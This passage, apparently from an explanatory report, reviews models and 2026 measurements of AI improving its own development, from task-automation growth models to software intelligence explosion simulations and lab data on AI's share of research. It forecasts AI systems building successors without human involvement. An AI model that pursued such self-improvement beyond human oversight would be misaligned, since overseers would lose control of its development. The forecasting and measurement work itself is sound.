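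Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. They set σ between tasks at 0.3 and ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of them. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Tasks done with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
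|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.009× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| Half of all labour, as a stand-in for cognitive work (a third of costs) | 1.2× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

Unlimited free software would raise Americans' income by about one per cent. If cognitive work were free and unlimited, their income would rise by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds of the economy would stay the same.

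The small numbers in the table depend heavily on the assumption that nothing else changes. If machines did all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take other jobs. If they were as good at those jobs as the existing workers, and σ were still 0.3, output would rise by nearly 50 per cent instead of 19. If investment also kept the capital stock in line with output, income would reach about 2.7 times its starting level. Retraining lawyers as electricians would be harder than this assumes, but the table describes the economy before it has adjusted at all.

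Jones and Tonetti's full model allows for adjustment and is based on a study of the past. By their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had kept improving as they did, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost.

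To measure how much work machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated. They call this step "heroic". By the tool's estimates, machines did a third of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and little remains of the historical result.

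They then let machines take over tasks in research as well as production and simulate future growth. In one simulation, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical pace. Income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be at constant growth, and growth reaches 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth is about 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

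The first simulation has three versions. In the long run, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, is rapid if they do all but a share that shrinks towards zero, and stagnates if they never do the last 3 per cent. For the first 75 years, the growth rates in the three versions are indistinguishable. If that is right, Nordhaus's tests could not have distinguished an economy heading for an explosion from one that would never reach it.

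The difference between an explosion in about 2060 and one within six years owes a lot to where each model starts. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb for how long a hyperbolic formula takes to reach infinity:

time = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate),

where Φ measures the strength of the whole loop, and explosive growth requires it to be above 1. In their faster simulation Φ is 2.06 and the economy starts out growing at 4.2 per cent a year, which gives 23 years. (The full simulation takes longer because the weak links delay it.) AI technology starts from a far higher rate. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. With the same Φ, a technology improving at that rate would reach infinity in about one year.

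### What the two camps disagree about

The dispute looks like one about σ, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes it largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. But the optimists' models can accommodate weak links. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

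The models differ mostly in x, the rate at which machines take over the work that people still do. Growth is x/(1 − σ), so a σ of 0.3 makes growth about 1.4 times x. Jones and Tonetti take x from history. It starts at 1.7 per cent a year in their slower simulation and 4 per cent in the faster one, which gives growth of about 2.4 and 5.7 per cent before any acceleration. If the human part of AI research instead halved every year, x would be 69 per cent, and with the same σ and enough computing power, research output would multiply by 2.7 each year. Changing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 has a much smaller effect than replacing a historical x with one that high.

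In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti on this point. He expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest case he attributes to them, because he thinks automation will come earlier than they are willing to consider. The historical rate is the better guide if AI takes over particular tasks, as earlier machines did, but a poor guide if a single system can learn most of the remaining tasks in a field within a few years. No past episode of automation tests that second possibility.

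Automating research may also affect chips and the economy as a whole differently. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will keep for decades include running a kindergarten class and caring for a patient with dementia. These tasks hold back total output, but designing a processor doesn't require automating them. They calculate that freezing automation in 1987 would have reduced the computer industry's later productivity growth by only 20 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for car making and 50 per cent for retail. A chart of chip performance could therefore bend upwards while economic growth hardly changed.

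Money would limit how long the two could diverge. If investment in AI hardware kept growing by 70 per cent a year, chipmakers would soon be unable to pay for their next factories unless AI had automated enough of the rest of the economy.

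## Forecasters' models of AI improving AI

A laboratory can use better software without waiting for new factories. If an algorithm halves the computation that an AI researcher needs, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers that same week on the chips it already owns. Many forecasters have therefore shifted their focus from chips to software, as Yudkowsky had by 2013, and their models often hold hardware fixed.

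### From all inputs to software alone

The earlier models still included both hardware and software. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson modelled spending on chips together with hardware and software research. As "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew in the model, AI systems could do a larger share of the world's cognitive tasks, including research, which sped up progress in both chips and software. The main output was the time between AI that could do a fifth of those tasks and AI that could do all of them, with a median of about three years. This estimate depended heavily on guesses about how much effective compute full automation requires and how much less is enough for the first fifth.

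By 2025 Davidson was working on a narrower question that requires neither guess. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth assume that AI systems can already do everything researchers at an AI company do. They hold computing power constant and ask whether software alone would then improve faster and faster.

Eth and Davidson expect the speed of progress to jump at the start. The computing power that trained a leading model in early 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy did the work of a good researcher, the laboratory would have far more research capacity than any has today. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guess that the extra capacity would shorten this to a month or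 two. After that, progress speeds up or slows down depending on the return to research, r.

### One starting speed, three outcomes

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. A laboratory's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more than two papers, because the easiest ideas have already been used. The table extends their example to ten doublings.

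| Papers needed for each doubling | r | Three doublings take | Five doublings take | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, … | 0.63 | 9.5 months | 26 months | 19 years |
| 2, 4, 8, … | 1 | 6 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 2, 3, 4.5, … | 1.7 | 4.6 months | 6.1 months | 7.5 months |

In the first row, the work triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. In the second row, the work and the workforce grow equally fast, so the doubling time stays the same. In the third, the work grows by 50% each time, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months. Research gets harder in all three rows, and the first doubling takes two months in each. Someone who measured only the growth rate during that doubling could not tell which row applied.

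Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 32-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from chips, spending and software combined. If r is 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the formula reaches infinity after about 81 days.

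### Where the estimates of r come from

As with chips, researchers can estimate r for software from the record of human work. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, for which Erdil and colleagues' central estimate was 1.4, within the wide interval already described. They also make a cruder calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm family improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which would make r about 4. They advise readers to be especially sceptical of that figure.

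Eth and Davidson then allow for gains that these measurements miss. Laboratories also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it (training it further for particular uses) and by giving it better prompts and tools. New systems can also do things that old ones could not do at all. Each of these might double r, raising the range to roughly 1 to 4. But all the historical progress happened while researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. To allow for a fixed supply, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, with the threshold of 1 still well inside it.

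Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make the same kind of adjustments one at a time:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Measured training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable systems, which are worth more than extra copies (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompts and tools bring further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
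| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines on which to find new easy ideas (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Software moves closer to its limits by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The fraction 9/16 comes from two measurements of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance. Fixing the performance level mostly excludes methods that help only on bigger machines. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress in language models depended on scale, which suggests that such an adjustment is necessary, but not how large it should be.

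The final figure of 1.2 is sensitive to the first adjustment. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 for that adjustment and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden chose 2. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, r would have been 1.02, barely above the threshold of 1. To account for the uncertainty, they let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulations, and it was above 1 in a little under 60 per cent of the draws.

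### Simulating the years after full automation

Davidson and Houlden's model is a version of the Jones equation with the level of software, S, in place of the level of technology:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β), with R = L^α · C^(1−α).

R is research input, L is thinking and C is computing power for experiments. The constant a sets the units, and α is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. The exponent λ again accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. AI systems do all the thinking, so L rises in proportion to S. C stays constant.

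Together, these imply that each doubling of software takes 2^(β − αλ) times as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates if αλ is greater than β, and r equals αλ/β when the supply of computing power is fixed. Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which gives r = 1.2. Each doubling then takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before, so most of the speed-up has to come from the initial jump in speed.

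To estimate that jump, Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers would multiply the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast would multiply it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. Five AI researchers they cite gave estimates that imply a factor of 10 when they answered directly, and 28 when they considered each source of the speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

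The remaining input is how far software can improve on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully automated system takes 10²⁸ operations to train, compared with about 10²⁴ for everything a human brain does in 30 years of learning. Software would therefore have to become roughly 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning. They then list ways it could surpass the brain, such as cleaner training data and algorithms too complicated for a genome to encode, though this part involves a lot of guesswork. They estimate the total improvement at 6 to 16 powers of ten, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year.

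The acceleration fades because the model lowers r by the same amount with every doubling, until r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of those doublings, and each doubling then takes longer than the one before.

In a single run of the formula with all the central values, the initial eightfold jump cuts software's doubling time from three months to about 11 days. The doubling time falls to a minimum of just under 10 days at the ninth doubling, is back at 11 by the fifteenth and reaches a month by the twenty-fifth. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which would have taken six and a half years at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden count this as about three and a quarter years of overall AI progress, because they attribute half of past progress to growth in computing power. If the pace had stayed at eight times the old one, software would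 have doubled 32 times in the year. So on the central values, the initial jump accounts for all the compression of progress, and the acceleration after it is too weak and brief to add to it over a year.

Other draws behave quite differently. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with random values from their ranges and report how often it squeezed several years of overall progress into a short period:

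| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% of runs | 41% of runs |
| At least 10 years | 18% of runs | 12% of runs |

The most extreme runs occur only when r is high and the limit is distant. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers to take no more than one significant figure seriously. They say the percentages apply only after full automation, and only if nobody stops to check safety or legal risk. But they also leave out growth in computing power, which would probably continue and speed up progress.

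Two variants test other simplifications. If software improves every ten days while a leading model takes months to train, training becomes the slowest step. Eth and Davidson suggest spending some of each efficiency gain on shorter training runs. A thirtyfold gain could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still leave a factor of ten for a better model. When Davidson and Houlden added such a rule, the results hardly changed. In the other variant, AI assistance builds up over five years instead of arriving at once. Because that simulation starts earlier, they gave it a higher r and more room to improve. The share of simulations in which ten years of progress happened in one year rose to 32 per cent.

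The formula for R is a more serious weakness. It sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments to 1, so enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports that at a slightly lower elasticity, about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today. That limit would leave the central run possible but rule out many of the extreme ones. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software-only acceleration would last beyond a single tenfold improvement in algorithms.

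### The AI Futures Project's models

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one stage of AI to the next without AI assistance, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work at each stage. This method relies less on r, but it needs a separate judgement for every stage. Their median estimate was eight months to get from an AI system that matches the best human programmers to one that is far better than any human AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden very roughly equate that step with six years of recent progress, and their own model gives about a 20 per cent chance of faster progress than that.

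The project's current model combines the two approaches. In the model, AI systems first take over coding, then acquire "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running, and both speed up further research. The date for automated coding depends largely on how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague put the doubling time of that length at 4 to 4.5 months, compared with an average of about seven since 2019. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, some 2,000 hours, requires seven doublings, which would take about two and a half years at the newer rate and four at the older one. The model's dates therefore depend heavily on a trend drawn from a few years of data, and on the length of task one thinks an automated programmer must manage.

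### Three loops with different delays

If software improved a million-fold on fixed hardware, a chart of chip price-performance would not change. The chart would bend only when factories produced chips designed by the improved AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore divides the process of AI improving AI into three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves software. In the second, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes each chip better. In the third, AI and robots build and run the factories, which increases the number of chips.

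| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room to improve before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | 12 powers of ten |
| Chip technology | many months to fit new methods into factories and make enough new chips | 65% | 6 powers of ten |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 5 powers of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

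The loop with the shortest delay is thus the least likely to sustain itself, though Davidson and colleagues stress that all these numbers are very rough. For the second loop, they note that chips can be printed within weeks of a new design, but replacing the existing stock takes far longer. AI chip sales had been doubling about once a year, so producing as many new chips as already existed might take a year. The estimates also leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

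The probabilities come from estimates of r in Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a companion note that they call rough. For software they put r at around 1. For chips they start from about 5, the figure from the industry's spending record, and reduce it to 3 because only part of the industry's research spending goes on thinking. They double that because better hardware also allows more capable AI, then lower it to about 4 to allow for easy improvements running out. For factories, if robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots build twice as much, which gives an r of 1. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1, unless raw materials become scarce faster than better methods can compensate.

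When several loops run together, their r values add up, as they did in the network model of chips and software. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined and 90 per cent for all three loops. They treat the loops as correlated, because if greater intelligence turned out not to help research much, all of the r values would be lower than they expect.

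The future of a hardware chart could therefore take several shapes. Software might improve about a thousandfold over a period of months and then stall, after which chip progress would gradually speed up over several years. Or software might never accelerate by itself, and the whole process would have to wait for factories and start at roughly today's pace. In the fastest scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, software gains are large enough to shorten the delays in the other two loops before software progress levels off.

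Davidson and colleagues also ask how fast the physical loops could eventually become. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about a week and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population of flies, including their brains, can double in days. This shows that matter can assemble computing machinery very quickly, but they acknowledge it doesn't show that a factory could do the same with chips that run any program. Nobody has a design for such a factory.

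### Gain, hardening and delay

Most of these models let an improvement speed up research as soon as someone finds it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into the equations. The paper measures capability by the logarithm of how cheaply an AI system can do a fixed set of research tasks, and uses four quantities to describe the loop:

- Gain is how much a small rise in capability would increase research productivity if the laboratory could use all of it.
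- Closure is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment.
- Hardening is how much the same rise in capability reduces the productivity of further research, because the easier improvements are gone.
- Delay is the time before an improvement returns as faster research.

The first three give a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = gain × closure / hardening.

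A small extra improvement leads to larger ones over successive rounds of development if the reproduction number is above 1, and its effect dies away if the number is below 1. This is the same threshold as before. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the gain is αλ = 0.3, closure is complete, and the hardening is β = 0.25, so the reproduction number, which equals their r, is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2.

Adding researchers or chips makes capability rise faster but, in the simplest version of the model, doesn't change the reproduction number. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A laboratory can advance quickly without one because it spends a lot, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold can look like ordinary growth for a long time.

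The delay limits how quickly amplification can show up. However fast research goes, the growth rate of a small extra improvement's effect cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay. With a half-year delay, the effect takes at least six months to double if the reproduction number is 2, and almost two years if it is 1.2. At that point, a laboratory that wants stronger amplification has to shorten its development cycle, because hiring more researchers will not help.

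Burtsev then simulates several strengths of feedback. Capability has a fixed upper limit, so hardening increases as capability approaches that limit. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, is halfway to the limit, and superintelligence is four fifths of the way. The last three columns show the number of years from 2026.

| Maximum gain | Highest reproduction number | AGI | Superintelligence | Interval |
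|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 74 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 13 | 25 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.45 |

Feedback far below the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Where the feedback number exceeds 1, it later falls back as the limit approaches, so these accelerations fade too. The shortest interval is slightly less than the half-year delay, because a fast-moving system can make a lot of progress using improvements it has already absorbed.

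The dates are illustrative, and Burtsev says that no direct measurements yet determine the gain, closure or hardening. The paper sets AGI at 2050 in the case without feedback because that was the median answer from a panel of experts. But the experts' forecasts presumably already included some help from AI in research, so adding feedback may count that help twice.

The model also covers several laboratories. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 more units there and 0.4 at the other, which copies or learns from it. Neither laboratory could sustain amplification alone, but together they produce 1.1 units for every unit they started with. Estimates based on a single company could therefore miss feedback that passes between companies through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs.

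### Forecasts based on judgement

In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey asking how likely it was that the rate of AI progress would triple within the next few years. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions.

Davidson and Houlden's far higher figure of 57 per cent assumes that full automation has already happened, whereas the people in METR's pilot also had to judge whether it would happen in time. Someone could therefore accept Davidson and Houlden's model and still give either the experts' 20 per cent or the superforecasters' 8 per cent. If a tripling could come only from full automation, and the 57 per cent were right, the experts' forecast would correspond to about a one in three chance of full automation before the deadline,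 and the superforecasters' forecast to about one in seven.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. These estimates don't cover how fast the work would go. If r is low or computing power is scarce, a successor built entirely by machines might arrive no sooner than one built by people. Clark knows more than most forecasters about what happens inside a leading laboratory, but his company has a large commercial stake in the answer.

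Burtsev took the 2050 date from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts repeatedly to track how their views change. The institute asked when most panel members would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms the great majority of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Burtsev reports that the 205 experts gave a median of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. They don't directly contradict Clark, because AI research is only one occupation and machines might take it over long before they could replace lawyers and accountants. But anyone who expects software progress to accelerate rapidly soon after machines take over AI research would have trouble explaining why the other occupations should take another two decades.

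The results of small surveys like METR's can also change a lot depending on who is chosen to participate, and forecasters with good records on short-term questions may not do as well on an event with no precedent. With the models, people can at least see which assumption produces a result and debate it separately.

### Experiments instead of more parameters

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill think further argument over the existing estimates would achieve little. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they write that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise. Counts of one laboratory's staff and chips leave out ideas from universities and competitors, and counts of papers in one field leave out ideas from neighbouring fields. Either omission can distort the estimates of effort and r. On the output side, it is hard to infer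 what caused growth from its average rate over several years. More elaborate models would have the same problems.

They argue that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. The contributions of researchers and computing power are hard to separate in the historical record because both grew together. A laboratory could separate them by giving comparable teams the same problem but different amounts of computing power, then comparing their progress. If teams with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress, thinking could largely replace experiments, and Davidson and Houlden's assumption would look reasonable. If they made little more than a tenth as much progress, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would achieve very little. One trial would cover only a short period and the ideas available at the time, so to measure how quickly r falls as software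 improves, a laboratory would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models.

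## What measurements show so far

No laboratory has published such a trial, so the evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development is indirect. Some figures measure how much of the research AI systems do, and others measure how quickly new models improve. Both rose sharply in 2026. Faster progress alone doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself, which would require each improvement to speed up research enough to produce another at least as large.

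### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues turn this condition into something a laboratory could measure. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort, so that the record of human research can help predict what AI researchers would achieve. In the notation of the Jones equation, a gain in algorithmic efficiency then changes the pace of discovery in two ways. It makes further ideas easier or harder to find, which φ measures. It also makes AI systems more capable, which raises research effort, and λ measures how much the extra effort helps. The acceleration sustains itself if

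φ + λ × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives a product of three terms:

λ/(1 − φ) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

The first term is r, the return to research.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes as a basket of more than 40 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems. It puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or 4.5 points for a doubling and 15 for a tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms work like more computation, so doubling algorithmic efficiency also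 adds 4.5 points, and the third term is 6.5.

The first term, r, can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, as Bloom and colleagues' figures allow for chips. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff at the leading laboratories and the computing power available for experiments have each also grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1.

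They found almost no direct evidence on the second term, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, the acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index adds about 15 per cent to research effort. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

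A rough check suggests a smaller effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying the three terms (1 × 0.087 × 6.5, where 0.087 is (ln 4)/16) gives about 0.56.

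With a product of 0.56, each round of the feedback loop adds less than the one before. If a laboratory doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, its models gain 4.5 points and its research effort rises by about 48 per cent. In the long run that extra effort improves efficiency by another 48 per cent, which is 0.56 of a doubling. The next round adds 0.32 of a doubling, and the total, including the first doubling, is about 2.3 doublings. If research effort rose by 15 per cent per point instead, the same 4.5 points would double it, and each doubling of efficiency would lead to another. For that to happen, engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

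### How far the estimate could be wrong

The reported fourfold gain is probably too high, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR trial (abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. The programmers thought the tools had cut their time by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when the tools were allowed. Those tools are long out of date, and so is the measured slowdown, but there is no obvious reason why people's judgement should have improved as much as the software. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

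Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs experiments. By one estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If their work has the same one-third weight in research effort, and the elasticity of substitution is 1, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point.

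An error in r could push the result the other way. Other estimates have efficiency improving by a factor of 2.5 to 10 per year, depending partly on whether they include only the first stage of training or every later improvement as well. At a factor of 10 per year, with the same growth in effort, r would be 2.1.

| Assumption | r | Extra research effort per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 1 | 9% | 0.56 |
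| Engineers' work is a third of research effort | 1 | 3% | 0.19 |
| Efficiency improves tenfold a year | 2.1 | 9% | 1.18 |
| Both changes | 2.1 | 3% | 0.39 |

Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower r unless algorithms were also improving faster.

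The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and AI probably helped more at some times than at others. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points had made engineers 17 per cent more productive and the last eight had multiplied their productivity by 3.4. The average would be the same, but the loop would already have been at the threshold in the second half of the period.

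Another way to estimate the second term uses what laboratories spend on running AI researchers. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running more copies imply that one point on the index is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the effect on total effort. Even at the top of that range, the share would have to be at least half for a point to add 15 per cent. Laboratories don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments.

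They ask laboratories for three kinds of data above all: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending divides among staff, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. For the second term, the best evidence would come from a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to productivity. To learn how far researchers and computing power can replace each other, laboratories could ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Asking managers would be cheaper than the trial Ho and Whitfill propose. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also calls the existing evidence insufficient and almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

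### How much of the research AI does

Most of those releases concern AI's share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. A typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

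The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since a long program can do less than a short one. Writing code is also only one step in the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, which the company describes as an example of Amdahl's law.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, which it calls a prototype. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used its internal messages and documents to grade its research work on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per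 cent of the work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, where AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement.

The 26 per cent is a share of the work, and AI may have taken over the easiest part. If that share took no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 1.35. Claude's help with the remaining work could matter more, but the index doesn't show how much time that help saves.

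OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Like Anthropic, it relied on its own measurements. Comparing the quality of decisions would give better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. That is real progress in research judgement, though Anthropic also ran this test itself.

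### Whether progress has sped up

If AI were doing much more of the research, and doing it well, models should be improving faster. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI thinks its index has followed a steeper trend since early 2024. AI agents are very unlikely to have caused that change, because it came about a year before Claude Code. After the change, the scores of publicly released models rose at a fairly steady rate until Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend.

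The measured speedup depends on where the new trend starts. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives Anthropic's figures from the time. With a break in the trend at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times the old rate. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, more than four times the old rate. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the second figure depends almost entirely on one unusually good model. Todd warned in May that this result might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic could not sustain.

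METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal records, staff and the scores of unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a wider range, 1.3 to 3, for the speed-up in capabilities on well-specified tasks.

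The new figure is almost the same as the 1.86 from April, but it no longer depends on a single model, because METR could include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Earlier estimates without all of these models were lower. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the technical report it issued with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but did not claim a sustained doubling. The estimate in the report for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. Charts of public models may therefore lag behind progress inside the laboratories.

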